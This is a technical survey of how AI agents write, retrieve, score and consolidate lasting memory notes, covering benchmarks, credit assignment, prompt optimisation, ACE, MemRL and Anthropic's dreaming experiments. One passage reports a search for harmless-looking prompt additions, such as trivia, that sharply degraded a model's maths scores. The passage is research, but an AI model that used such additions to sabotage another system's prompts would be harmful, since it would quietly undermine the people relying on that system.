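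If the false note appears in 80% of tasks and the agent follows it 90% of the time, it causes errors in 72% of tasks. The true notes would have to raise success by more than 72 percentage points to offset this. An agent without notes has to look or guess each time, which is slow but gives it a chance of being right. In the billing project, an agent without the seeding note would probably read the test setup, see that the tests now seed themselves and carry on, while an agent with the note has no reason to look.

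A false note is also hard to screen out by ordinary means because it is still about the right subject. Similarity search, for example, will rank the old seeding note highly for any question about seeding.

The figures are better evidence of the mechanism than of the size of the problem in real agents. Zhou and colleagues ran the tool tests with a fixed program instead of a language model, including a version with real data files that gave nearly the same results (20.3%, 29.8% and 95.0%). They also supplied neat keys so that the software could always identify which notes were in conflict, but a note such as "Do not change the refund code until Sam returns" has no such key.

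In another simulation, a user's preferences changed. After the change, an agent with append-only memory succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for an agent with no memory. A version of TEPA that tests each note before relying on it succeeded 87.2% of the time, but over the whole run it did no better than having no memory.

Zhou and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on a public test in which newer facts replace older ones. Append-only memory scored 58.3%, and TEPA scored 89.0%. Overwriting the old fact also scored 89.0%, since the test states each new fact outright and it doesn't have to be inferred from failures. TEPA scored 4% on questions that required linking several facts, so retiring false notes does little when the difficulty is finding a chain of true ones.

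### How one note affects later tasks

A false or badly worded note does more damage if the agent applies it widely, and even a note that works on some tasks can hurt on others. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from misapplied notes in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, using a benchmark of code repairs with recurring families of tasks. Their agent saves instructions that it has tested on one family, but with a shared memory it uses them on every family. When the agent could retrieve an instruction only for the family it came from, with everything else unchanged, average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816.

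Shared memory can cancel the benefit of learning. Across 27 streams of tasks in random order, the restricted memory beat the shared one by 0.063 and beat an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so the shared memory did slightly worse than no updates at all.

*When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) gives an example of a correct record misleading an agent. In a simulated household, an agent first learned tasks like "put a bowl on the fridge", and then tasks like "put a *clean* bowl on the fridge". It stored complete records of what it did. The records from the first set show it picking up the object, carrying it and putting it down, without washing it. An agent that began the cleaning tasks with an empty store reached 80.5% success, and one that already had the earlier records reached 71.0%. Almost all of the harm was on tasks that the agent couldn't do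 without memory, where it was most likely to copy the wrong record and success dropped by 26 points.

Short general lessons, distilled by the model from the same experience, did not have this effect. The agent that carried them over scored 72.0%, while one that started fresh with the same method scored 65.5%. But both agents that had seen the earlier tasks scored about the same in the end, and the full records were much better when the tasks were all alike. This fits the LoCoMo result, where raw text also did best. Detail helps when the next task closely resembles the last but can mislead when the similarity is superficial.

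Errors can also pass from note to note. Zhang and colleagues had a model update its lessons after every puzzle, using the earlier lessons as input for the later ones. This did worse than writing all the lessons at once, and they suggest the reason is that small mistakes in the early lessons shaped the rest. Du warns about this pollution, but Zhang and colleagues inferred it from their results and did not trace a bad lesson through the store.

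### Learning new things and keeping old ones

Researchers call the ability to learn new things plasticity and the ability to retain old ones stability. Models that learn through changes to their weights tend to trade one for the other, because new training overwrites what the model learned earlier. The problem also arises when memory is a store of text. Adding a note doesn't erase another, but the model can read only so many notes at a time, so old and new ones compete for space. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that writes notes freely learns quickly but also fills the store with duplicates and contradictions that interfere with what it already knew.

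*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to show this trade-off. The benchmark gives agents streams of tasks in coding, research and reasoning. Some streams are built so that an earlier task contains something a later one can reuse, such as part of a solution or a way of working. Others, called naive streams, don't guarantee this.

The memory designs performed about the same on the naive streams, but on the controlled streams they differed clearly in how well they picked up new skills. On naive streams and held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. A design that learns well from related tasks may therefore hurt performance on unrelated ones, and a developer who tests only on related tasks won't see this.

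Hu and colleagues measured the trade-off in a simulated grid world where an agent first learned a mix of tasks (going to objects, picking them up, opening doors) and then learned to find objects. They compared ways of storing the same lessons. When the agent stored each lesson as a separate entry, its earlier experience raised its score on the new task by 15 points compared with learning that task from scratch, but its score on the old tasks fell by 10 points. When it stored the lessons from each attempt as one bundle, its score on the new task rose by 9 points and its score on the old tasks did not fall.

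The agent had to search the grid square by square to find objects, so hundreds of attempts produced hundreds of nearly identical lessons. When the agent went back to the old tasks, its memory searches often returned these lessons instead of the older notes, which were still stored.

With separate entries, the agent scored 32% on the new task when it learned from scratch and 47% when it had earlier experience, which is the 15-point gain. The same agent scored 49% with no memory at all. The bundled design did better on the new task, reaching 55%. On the old tasks, the design with separate entries started 10 points ahead, but both ended at 65.5%. Hu and colleagues ran each condition only twice, on 100 test tasks, so differences of a few points could be chance.

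### What researchers measure and what they neglect

Many of the best-known scores come from tests of recall, such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval. LongMemEval pairs each question with a chat history of about 115,000 tokens and, according to *Hippocampus* (2026), also covers facts that change and questions the system should decline to answer. Locomo-Plus comes closer to testing behaviour, because answers must respect earlier remarks. But an agent could do well on all of these tests without getting better at its job.

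Newer benchmarks test whether agents improve at tasks. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists several besides AgentCL. LifelongAgentBench uses tasks that depend on one another, SWE-Bench-CL puts software issues from one project in sequence, and *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) covers six fields, from database queries to strategy games. *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* argues that tests that treat memory as a fixed add-on hide how it changes with use.

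Neither group shows directly which step failed, since each mostly reports a final score. Letta, a company that builds agents with lasting memory, describes a private benchmark in *evaluating memory in production agents*. The benchmark separately scores whether an agent follows its notes, finds them at the right moment, turns details into lasting lessons, and edits its store without damaging it.

*MemDev-Bench* (2026), which draws on the histories of real software projects, runs every memory system with the same agent (Claude Code), model and limit of 200 turns per task, so a difference in score should come from the memory. The result may still not carry over to another model, because models differ widely in how they use the same harness and memory (*SCLATE*, 2026).

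Comparing scores across papers is risky, because each paper may use its own data, grader and answering model, and Du notes that the field has no shared standard. For example, Mem0's 92.5 on LoCoMo can't be compared with the 77.3% that Yuan and colleagues got from their copy of Mem0's older design, because the two tests differ in much more than the memory system.

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory by the stage of the memory life cycle each one covers. Many covered more than one.

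| Stage | Works, out of 435 |
|---|---|
| Retrieving | 269 |
| Writing | 200 |
| Auditing how the agent used a memory | 88 |
| Forgetting | 66 |
| Rolling back a bad memory and the decisions based on it | 27 |

The counts are estimates, and the true imbalance may be larger because most of the searches targeted work on the neglected stages. But the share of works on auditing, forgetting or rollback rose from 12% of those published in 2023 to 46% in 2026. None of the 435 works reports how often a system recovered after its memory was corrupted, or what resources recovery took.

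## Why might a prompt be the cause?

A developer whose agent keeps misusing its notes could blame the model, the search, the wording of the instructions, or the idea of getting memory from a prompt at all. That last problem would be the most serious, because rewording the prompt wouldn't fix it.

The argument against prompting is that an agent writing a note has to guess what a later session will need. Any benefit comes days or weeks later, and a prompt gives the agent no feedback on whether it guessed right, so it can repeat the same mistake many times.

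### Writing without feedback

According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, the value of a note may not be clear until a hundred or more steps after the agent wrote it, by which time the harness has summarised and pruned the store several times. Feedback from a task can still change the notes, so on Thursday the billing agent could correct the seeding note or add a detail to it. But the memory policy stays the same, so success on Thursday doesn't make the agent more likely to record setup steps in the next project. In symbols, $M_t$ becomes $M_{t+1}$ while $\pi^{\text{mem}}_{t+1} = \pi^{\text{mem}}_t$.

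Agents get feedback on reading notes much sooner than on writing them. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of memory in agents that handle images as well as text, suggests this is one reason systems that improve during use mostly improve how they retrieve notes, and rarely how they write or merge them. An agent can often tell within a step or two that a note it opened is useless, but if it never wrote a useful note, it has no way to notice what it is missing.

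Even when a result does arrive, someone has to work out what caused it. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a user who rejects an itinerary. The lesson might apply to that one session, to that user, or to everybody, and the failure might have come from a bad note, a bad search, or bad reasoning with good notes. Every write also changes what later sessions start from, so two runs that differ in one early note soon differ in many other ways. To measure what Monday's note was worth, a researcher would have to run Thursday's session twice from the same starting point, with and without the note. Ordinary users have no reason to do that.

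The claim that a prompt can't learn from results is strictly true only if nobody edits the prompt. A developer who sees the agent forget setup steps can add a sentence about them, and some systems have a model revise its own instructions after failures. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* acknowledges that such methods are flexible, but argues that they work by trial and error and struggle to trace a late failure to a particular early decision. The argument against edited prompts is therefore that the feedback is slow and coarse.

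### Memory as a partially observable decision process

Du compares agent memory to a partially observable decision process, and that model makes the argument more exact. Huo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AtomMem*, use it to describe an agent that manages its own memory. The state of the process has two parts:

$$s_t = (s_t^{\text{env}},\ s_t^{\text{mem}})$$

The state has two parts, the outside world and everything in the memory store. Each action also has two parts. One acts on the world, for instance with a web search, and the other creates, reads, updates or deletes memory entries. The agent sees only some of the world and some of its memory. The memory it sees consists of a scratchpad that the harness always shows and any entries it requested in the previous step.

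On Thursday, the billing agent doesn't know that the tests need sample customers. If its note about this is in an unopened file, it doesn't know that the note exists either. It could discover the requirement by running the tests and the note by opening the file. Both take effort, so the agent has to decide whether to read its memory, as it does with any other action.

An ideal memory in this setting is what statisticians call a sufficient statistic, a summary that predicts as well as the full record. Let $h_t$ be the agent's whole history and $G_t$ the total reward it will collect from now on, assuming it acts well afterwards. The memory $M_t$ is sufficient if, for every action $a$,

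$$\mathbb{E}[G_t \mid h_t, a] = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid M_t, a]$$

Suppose two histories differ only in whether the owner once sent a message from a train. If that difference doesn't change the expected reward of any action, the ideal memory drops it. The memory has to keep the seeding rule, because the rule changes the expected reward of running the tests straight away. Du adds that a real agent has to get as close to this ideal as its storage and computing limits allow.

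The expectation is over future tasks, so a prompted model has to estimate it from general knowledge and any hints in the prompt. Training can instead estimate it by sampling many attempted tasks. For example, Han and colleagues reward each note-taking session partly with the average score on the questions asked in the same run.

Training doesn't remove the credit problem, though. Huo and colleagues give one reward at the end of a task and subtract the average reward for repeated attempts at the same task. If one attempt in four succeeds, the successful one gets a credit of $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, and the software applies that credit to everything the model wrote in the attempt, including useless notes. Useful notes should still gain credit over many attempts, because they appear more often in the successful ones. *HiMPO* (2026), which describes a training method that scores each note separately,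 calls the simpler kind of credit "causally entangled". Huo and colleagues also empty the memory store before every new task, so although their model describes the problem well, their training never gives credit for a note that helps in a later session.

### What is a note worth?

When the store has a size limit, the writer has to rank notes. Chen and Cheng (2026), in *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions*, define the value of keeping one set of notes instead of another by how much it reduces expected future loss. If each decision needs only one note, and the agent always applies it correctly, the value of a store is the sum, over all its notes, of the chance that a later decision needs the note times the loss the note would prevent.

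The same reasoning works with tokens. Suppose a note costs $w$ tokens to write and $r$ tokens to read in each of $N$ sessions, and saves $s$ tokens in every session that needs it. If $p$ is the share of sessions that need it, the note pays off when

$$Nps > w + Nr, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{r}{s} + \frac{w}{Ns}$$

Suppose a note takes 100 tokens to write and 100 to read in each of 50 sessions, or 5,100 in all. If it saves 4,000 tokens in each session that needs it, it saves tokens overall when more than about 2.6% of sessions need it, or at least two of the 50. If it saves only 400 tokens each time, the threshold rises to 25.5%, or 13 sessions. The 100 tokens for writing barely affect either threshold. Whether the note saves tokens overall depends mainly on how often sessions need it and how much it saves each time, and an instruction to "save important facts" includes neither number.

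The thresholds also depend on the design of the store. The second row below assumes that the harness loads only a 20-token index line each session and that the agent opens the full note exactly when it needs it. The third row assumes that the harness always loads the full note and that the note misleads the agent in 1% of sessions, wasting 10,000 tokens each time.

| | Saves 4,000 tokens when needed | Saves 400 tokens when needed |
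|---|---|---|
| Full note loaded every session | 2.6% | 25.5% |
| Index line loaded, note opened when needed | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| Full note loaded, occasionally misleading | 5.1% | 50.5% |

Real prompts are usually better than "save important facts". OpenAI, for example, lists stable preferences, recurring workflows, tech stacks, project conventions and known pitfalls as things Codex can remember. These categories are rough substitutes for the missing numbers, since a recurring workflow is by definition something that later sessions will need. They are enough to show that the seeding note is worth keeping, because it took a long search to learn and matters every time someone runs the tests. They are less help in deciding whether to keep a fact that saves 400 tokens and might come up in a fifth of sessions, or in a third.

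What an agent should save can also depend on facts that aren't in the conversation. Chen and Cheng imagine someone telling an agent, "We can move it to Friday", when the agent has room to save either the date or a link to the person who approves changes. The date is more useful if the speaker has the authority to move the event, and the link is more useful if they are only offering advice. In 64 simulated cases, changing the speaker's authority always changed which choice was better, while changing only their job title never did.

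In another simulation, Chen and Cheng kept the evidence fixed and changed which kind of refund mistake was more expensive. A writer that had learned from the results of its earlier choices switched to a different note in 243 of 400 cases. A writer that used a fixed four-factor score never switched, and its total losses were higher (1,638 against 1,249). Feedback cut losses by 38.5% when a writer started with wrong estimates, but made the results slightly worse when the starting estimates were right. A writer whose prompt already contains good estimates may therefore lose little by getting no feedback.

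### How much does guessing cost?

Shen and Li (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient State Representations*, tried to measure how much worse an agent does when it has to choose what to keep before knowing what will matter. Their agent plays text-based cooking games, where it explores a house, reads a recipe and prepares the meal. One copy of a small model, the writer, rewrites a summary of at most 128 tokens after every step. Another copy, the reader, acts using only that summary and the latest observation.

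One study compared the choices the reader made with the full history, with the best of several summaries written in hindsight, and with the summary the writer actually produced. The gap between the full history and the hindsight summary is the loss from limited space. The gap between the hindsight summary and the actual one is the loss from the writer's choices, which the study calls write-time regret.

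The summaries had enough space for the facts the reader needed. The reader won 97.8% of games with the full history, and about as many with a summary of the true facts that took only roughly 47 tokens. It won at most 17% with summaries from prompted writers, across five different prompts. Regret also grew with the number of rewrites a fact had to pass through.

This shows that the writer caused the failure, but it is weaker evidence that a lack of feedback was the reason. In the games with long delays, the writer had already read the recipe, so it had the information needed to identify the facts that mattered, but it still dropped them. Shen and Li also used only models with four billion weights, and a larger model might drop fewer of these facts.

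They then trained the writer on how well the reader did later. When the reader needed facts soon after seeing them, the win rate on new games rose from 3.3% to 10.4%. At long delays they found no clear gain. Keeping a fact helps only if every later rewrite keeps it too. The writer usually dropped it a few steps later, so training gave little reward for keeping it.

### Remembering for a long time and assigning credit over a long time

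A long memory and a long wait for a reward are easy to confuse because both involve events that are far apart. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) separates them. It defines a task's memory length as how far back an agent has to look to act well or to predict what comes next, and its credit assignment length as how many steps pass before the best action starts to earn more in total than the alternatives.

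One experiment used two versions of a maze that differ by a single step. In both, a long corridor leads to a junction with two possible goals, and a clue near the start shows which goal is right. In the passive version, the agent starts on the clue. It has to remember the clue until the junction, but it learns immediately whether each step was good, because any step in the wrong direction is penalized at once. Small Transformers, the type of network that language models use, solved this version with up to 1,500 steps between the clue and the choice. LSTMs, an older type that keeps a running summary, started to fail at 250.

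In the active version, the clue is one step to the left of the start, so the agent has to walk away from the goal to see it. That step earns no reward until the end. Transformers did better than LSTMs when the delay was about 100 steps, but both failed at 250. The Transformers could remember a clue for that long, and they did reach the junction, so Ni and colleagues concluded that the networks had failed to learn that the first step was worthwhile.

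A bigger context window or a better database is like a longer memory in the passive maze. Writing a note is more like the step to the left, since it takes effort now and helps only if a much later session uses it. By this analogy, giving an agent better storage won't teach it which notes to write.

The analogy is limited because these networks were small and learned the maze from scratch, while a language model told to check the clue first would presumably succeed on its first try. An instruction can replace credit assignment when its author already knows which actions lead to reward. Ni and colleagues' agents were also trained on their own results and still failed, so the maze is better evidence that delayed rewards are hard to learn from than that prompts are worse than training.

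### Three rival explanations

Perhaps the models just aren't good enough yet. An experienced engineer understands the work well enough to write a useful handover note without hearing whether anyone read it. Language models have learned from a lot of documentation, much of it written by people who had seen what happens when a manual leaves something out. Some knowledge about delayed payoffs may therefore already be in the weights, and a model that understood billing software well enough would see that the seeding rule matters and the train doesn't. The results of Zhang and colleagues count somewhat against this, since even GPT-5.5 did worse with its own notes than without any.

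Bad storage or retrieval could also explain a lot. A perfect note doesn't help if the search doesn't return it. The harness could avoid predicting what will be needed by keeping every transcript and searching them once the request is known. Raw conversation did beat extracted facts in the LoCoMo tests by Yuan and colleagues. Du argues that having a memory often matters more than which model an agent uses, and reports that on MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks over several sessions, replacing an active memory with a long context alone cut completion from over 80% to about 45%. Huo and colleagues ran several hand-designed memory systems with the same small model, and the systems' average scores ranged from 17.9 to 51.4. Training their own system added only 8.5 points.

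But an agent that keeps everything still has to choose what matters when it reads, by finding one useful line in months of transcripts. Keeping everything also doesn't help with lessons that nobody stated. The billing agent worked out the seeding rule from a failed test and a long search, and without a note it would have to work the rule out again from the transcript each time.

The third possibility is that the instructions are poor. "Save important facts" is a bad instruction, and a better one could describe the tasks ahead, give examples and explain which mistakes are serious. Shen and Li tested something like this by telling the writer always to keep the locations of food, tools and appliances, which containers and doors were open, and the map of the house. When the reader needed the facts soon, the agent won 14.4% of the new games with this rule, more than it did after training. The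 rule's regret was also lower at every delay, but the agent still lost most of its games. The rule required no feedback, but its author knew what the games would require and so had in effect supplied the missing numbers. Someone starting an unfamiliar project can't write such a rule, and each project would need a different one.

### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing one thing and keeping everything else fixed. They could train the weights on the results of memory actions, replace the store and its search, rewrite the prompt, or switch to a newer model.

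| Main problem | Only the weights change | Only the store changes | Only the prompt changes | Only the model generation changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback on writing | Large gain, which the best prompt can't match, especially when notes pay off late | Small gain, since the agent finds the same poor notes more easily | Gain only on needs that the prompt's author foresaw | Small gain, unless the new model has had memory training |
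| Weak model | Some gain, which a stronger untrained model matches | Small gain | Small gain, since the model follows good instructions badly | Large gain, on memory and on other tasks |
| Bad storage or retrieval | Small gain, since good notes still don't reach the model | Large gain with the same notes | Small gain | Small gain |
| Poor instructions | A gain that a better prompt matches | Small gain | Large gain, for old and new models alike | Some gain, if the new model guesses what a vague prompt meant |

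Three of the four explanations predict a gain from training, so a gain alone does not show that prompting was the problem. The trained model has to beat the same model with the best prompt anyone can write. Both sides of the comparison also have to use the same model to answer from the notes. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) points out that Memory-R1, an earlier system, trained both the model that manages the notes and the model that answers from them, so its gain could have come from either. Hy-Memory trains only the model that manages the notes.

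Feedback doesn't have to change the language model's weights. In *Memory as a Controlled Process*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged and added a small table that scores memory operations, such as a shallow search, a deep search or a clean-up, in different situations. After each task, the software raises or lowers the scores of the operations it used. With GPT-4.1-mini, the table and two smaller additions raised average success by 2.6 to 4.2 points over the underlying memory system. If the problem is a lack of feedback, a developer may be able to supply it without fine-tuning. But Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the table gives a clean-up no credit for helping a later task. The same delay between an action and its benefit makes notes hard to judge.

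Changing the model generation is the easiest of the four tests to run but the hardest to interpret. If performance jumps, the newer model may be stronger in general, which would support the weak-model explanation, or its developer may have trained it on memory tasks without saying so, which would support the feedback argument.

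## How much can better prompts and better storage fix?

Once an agent is running, its harness can record how each task went and use the results to rewrite the memory prompt, correct the notes, or change which notes the agent sees. If that works well enough, the agent gets its feedback without anyone training the model.

There is a good argument that it should work, because a transcript contains much more information than a training reward, which is a single number. Suppose the billing agent forgot to write the seeding note on Monday, and the tests failed again on Thursday. A reward of 0 records only the failure, but the two transcripts contain the error message, the long search that solved the problem the first time, and a notes file with no line about seeding. A model that reads them could identify what was missing after one failure, while reinforcement learning might need hundreds of attempts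 to pick up the same pattern. The fix is also text, so a person can check it, and a developer can use it with a commercial model whose weights they can't access.

### Rewriting the instructions

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automated the trial and error that a developer would otherwise do by hand. Their method needs some practice tasks, a way to score them, and a starting prompt, which can be a single line. The software then repeats this cycle:

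1. It picks one of the prompts it has so far and runs it on a few practice tasks.
2. It collects the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
3. It gives all of this to a language model, which works out what in the prompt led to the failures and writes a new version.
4. It runs the new version on the same few tasks. If the average score rises, it tests the prompt on a larger validation set and keeps it. Otherwise it discards it.

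When the budget runs out, the software returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

Always picking the best prompt in step 1 tends to get the search stuck refining one idea. GEPA instead picks at random from the prompts that have the top score on at least one validation task, favouring those that lead on many tasks. It excludes a prompt if another does better overall without doing worse on any task. On four benchmarks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompt, compared with 6.1 points for always picking the best.

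GEPA improved the prompts of one system that answers questions by searching a document collection twice. The starting prompt for the second search was one line that named its inputs and its output. GEPA's version filled most of a page. It explained that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question is about, and that the second should look for what is missing instead of paraphrasing the question. It included an example in which the question is about a whole region but the first search finds the population of a small parish.

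Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, which they used to train the weights of the same small model, Qwen3 8B. The model averaged 45.2 across six benchmarks with its starting prompts, 48.9 after GRPO and 54.9 with GEPA's prompts. GRPO used 24,000 attempts on each benchmark, compared with an average of about 3,900 for GEPA. GRPO did better only on AIME, a set of competition maths problems, where it scored 38 to GEPA's 32. The prompts written for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average from 53.0 to 62.0, not far below the 65.2 it reached with prompts written for it directly.

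None of the six benchmarks tests memory between sessions. To improve a note-writing prompt this way, a developer would have to make each practice task a pair of sessions, such as one on Monday and one on Thursday, and score the second. If Thursday's tests failed because a setup step was missing, the model that revises the prompt could add a rule about recording setup steps. This provides the delayed feedback that is normally missing when revising the prompt, but only for the delays and kinds of work the developer included in the practice tasks.

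Agrawal and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, to find harmless-looking additions that would make a prompt worse. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 mini's score on AIME from 76% to 10%. Most of the drop came from the trivia interacting with a strict formatting rule, which led the model to end its answers with the literal placeholder from the instructions. Irrelevant notes probably do much less harm than text designed to lower scores, but loading them can still hurt performance.

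### Editing a memory instead of rewriting it

GEPA produces a prompt and stops. An agent in daily use keeps having new experiences, so its memory has to keep growing. The usual way to control the growth is to have a model rewrite the whole memory, but a rewrite can lower the agent's accuracy. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested Dynamic Cheatsheet, an existing system that rewrites its entire memory after every task. They ran it on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email and file storage. After 60 tasks the memory was 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote the memory in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent reached with no memory.

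They call this context collapse. The example comes from a single run, so it doesn't show how often collapse happens. It fits the ARC puzzle results of Zhang, Lin and colleagues, although the loss there was gradual and here almost everything was lost at once.

The remedy, called ACE, never lets the model rewrite the whole memory. It keeps a "playbook" of separate bullet points, each with an identifier and two counters for how often it helped and how often it did harm. One model call attempts the task and marks which bullets were useful or misleading. Another reads the transcript and draws out lessons. A third turns the lessons into a few new bullets, and ordinary code adds them to the playbook and updates the counters. The code also removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings, either after each update or only when the playbook gets too long. In the billing project, a lesson about invoice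 rounding would add a bullet and leave the one about seeding unchanged.

On AppWorld's standard tasks, ACE raised the average score of an agent running DeepSeek-V3.1 from 53.3 to 70.3. With only the incremental updates removed, the score was 56.9. So about 13 of the 17 points depended on how the software updated the memory, which involves no training and depends little on the wording of the prompts. With the harder tasks included, ACE averaged 59.4, GEPA 46.4 and the plain agent 42.4.

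GEPA and ACE give opposite advice about prompt length. Agrawal and colleagues found that the better prompt optimisers tended to produce shorter prompts, while Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that models do better with long, detailed playbooks and can pick out what matters for themselves. The difference may come from the tasks. Operating a dozen apps requires many small rules about each one, while HotpotQA, one of GEPA's benchmarks, often needs only brief instructions, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues accept. Even ACE did as well with a limit of 10,000 tokens as with 100,000 on a financial labelling task.

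ACE depends on feedback about whether the agent succeeded. On AppWorld it did almost as well without the correct answers (57.2), because code that fails to run is a fairly clear signal. The financial labelling task gives no such signal, and without the correct answers, an agent that updated its playbook as it went scored 67.3%, below the 70.7% it got with no playbook. Occasional harmful lessons were less of a problem. When the researchers had a model insert them at every fifth step, accuracy was 5.4 points above the plain model, and it fell below the plain model only when the inserting model did so at every step.

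### Scoring notes by their results

ACE's counters record whether a bullet helped. *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds its design around a similar score. The language model stays fixed, and the software learns from success and failure which notes to show it.

Each entry in the store has a description of a past task, a summary of what the agent did, and a score $Q$ for how useful the entry has been. When a new task arrives, the software first collects a handful of entries from similar tasks. It then ranks them by

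$$(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{similarity} + \lambda\cdot Q$$

with both quantities rescaled so that they are comparable, and gives the best few to the model. After the task, it updates the score of every entry it used:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

The reward $r$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the score changes. Suppose the seeding note starts at 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.3. A successful session raises its score to 0.65, and a failure after that lowers it to 0.455. A note that keeps turning up in failed sessions falls in the ranking even if its text closely matches the request.

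MemRL falls between prompted memory and a learned memory policy. It uses reinforcement learning, but the learned values are numbers in the store, where a person can inspect them. Learning changes only how the system reads from memory. The model still summarises each attempt using a fixed prompt.

Equal weight on similarity and usefulness ($\lambda = 0.5$) worked best. With similarity alone, the agent stopped improving early, and with usefulness alone, its results became erratic because it used notes barely related to the task. With the store frozen after training, the agent succeeded on 79.4% of new tasks from four benchmarks, compared with 70.9% without memory. The best competing memory system reached 76.6%, and an ordinary similarity search over past experience reached 76.5%. Searching past experience by similarity therefore added about six points, and learning which records to trust added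 about three more.

The scores add little when tasks have little in common. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, MemRL eventually solved 60.6%. A version that learned only from its earlier attempts at the same question solved 61.0%.

A success rate is also a crude measure of a note's value. If the agent reads three notes and succeeds, all three scores go up, as the MemRL paper acknowledges. A note that usually comes up in easy tasks will earn a high score whether or not it helps. *Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a plain success rate treats a note that worked once in one try the same as one that worked 97 times in 100. TEPA's formula would handle that case, scoring the first 0.67 and the second 0.96. It wouldn't address the other objection in *Memory as Belief*, that a note's value depends on the task. Advice to search a structure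 recursively, for example, may work well on small problems but crash the program on large ones.

One system works out which notes helped by running the task again without each note in turn. If the agent succeeds with all the notes and fails without one of them, that note gets the credit. With five notes, this takes five extra runs, which is reasonable in a laboratory but not when each run has real effects, such as sending invoices. The system then uses the results to train a small add-on model that estimates how useful a note will be for the task at hand. The agent's own weights stay fixed, but managing its memory now involves training a model.

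### Dreaming

ACE and MemRL learn from each task as it ends. Dreaming happens later, when the agent is idle, and can review many sessions at once. 机器之心's report on Anthropic's experiments traces the idea to researchers at Letta and UC Berkeley, who proposed that a model should use the time between requests to reorganise the information it already has.

*Sleep-time Compute* (2025) tests whether a model does better if it can work on the background to a maths problem before it sees the question. The paper compares this with pass@k, which lets the model answer several times and counts the problem as solved if any answer is right, so it assumes that someone can always pick out the correct one. Working ahead did better than pass@k on every task and model, for the same number of tokens used after the question arrived. At some token limits, though, a model that did no advance work and reasoned for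 longer did slightly better than one that worked ahead. The comparison leaves out the tokens used in advance, so working ahead is most worthwhile when many later questions draw on the same material.

Anthropic released dreaming to developers as a research preview in May 2026. Its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memory stores, looks for patterns and tidies the notes. OpenAI's Codex similarly consolidates notes from idle sessions in the background.

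Anthropic has since published several experiments on dreaming, which 机器之心 describes. In one, Claude wrote a false note while playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. It had to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance on the west side and its exit on the east. A one-way ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the road they came from. Claude used a building near the entrance as a landmark, but wrote down that the building was on the east side. It therefore left the building believing it had already crossed the mountain, recorded Mt. Moon as finished, and walked off the ledge. The navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude concluded that it had merely gone too far west.

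The researchers then ran a dreaming pass over the folder that contained the false note. Claude compared its notes with the session records, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected note, it went back through the mountain and reached the next city. In the run that kept the false note, it fell back to the earlier road three times and never reached the city. This is one mistake in one game, and the researchers knew that the folder contained it. But it shows that a dreaming pass can check a belief against everything that happened before and after, which a note-taker can't easily do in the middle of a task.

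A larger experiment used dreaming to build a wiki, a set of linked pages that Claude writes and maintains, from the internal files of Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. There were about 350,000 files, containing about 420 million tokens. Over 128 sessions, agents running Claude Opus 5 explored the files, wrote and corrected pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the originals. The researchers wrote 25 questions about the company and graded each answer against a list of criteria. Claude met 13% of the criteria using a wiki from two sessions of dreaming, and 48% using the wiki from all 128.

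| What Claude could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki alone, after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki alone, after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search alone | 53% |
| Search and wiki together | 61% |

The wiki alone never performed as well as search, so its value was in helping Claude find things in the originals. With both the wiki and search, Claude also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than with search alone. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (2026), a Korean summary of the work, notes that this saving doesn't count the computing needed to build and maintain the wiki. With only 25 questions, an eight-point difference could be much smaller or larger on another set.

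The wiki helped more with 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which needed information from several documents. Claude scored 87% using a wiki and 73% using search alone. In another legal task, where a search could usually find each required fact in a single file, the wiki made no clear difference. In a third, Claude was supposed to condense ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a wiki, but the result was 68 pages and 203 kilobytes, 1.77 times the size of the originals.

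The wiki improved over 128 sessions of rewriting, but the ARC lessons got worse over ten rounds. One likely reason is that the wiki agents could check their writing against the source files at any time, while the ARC model was building on its own earlier lessons.

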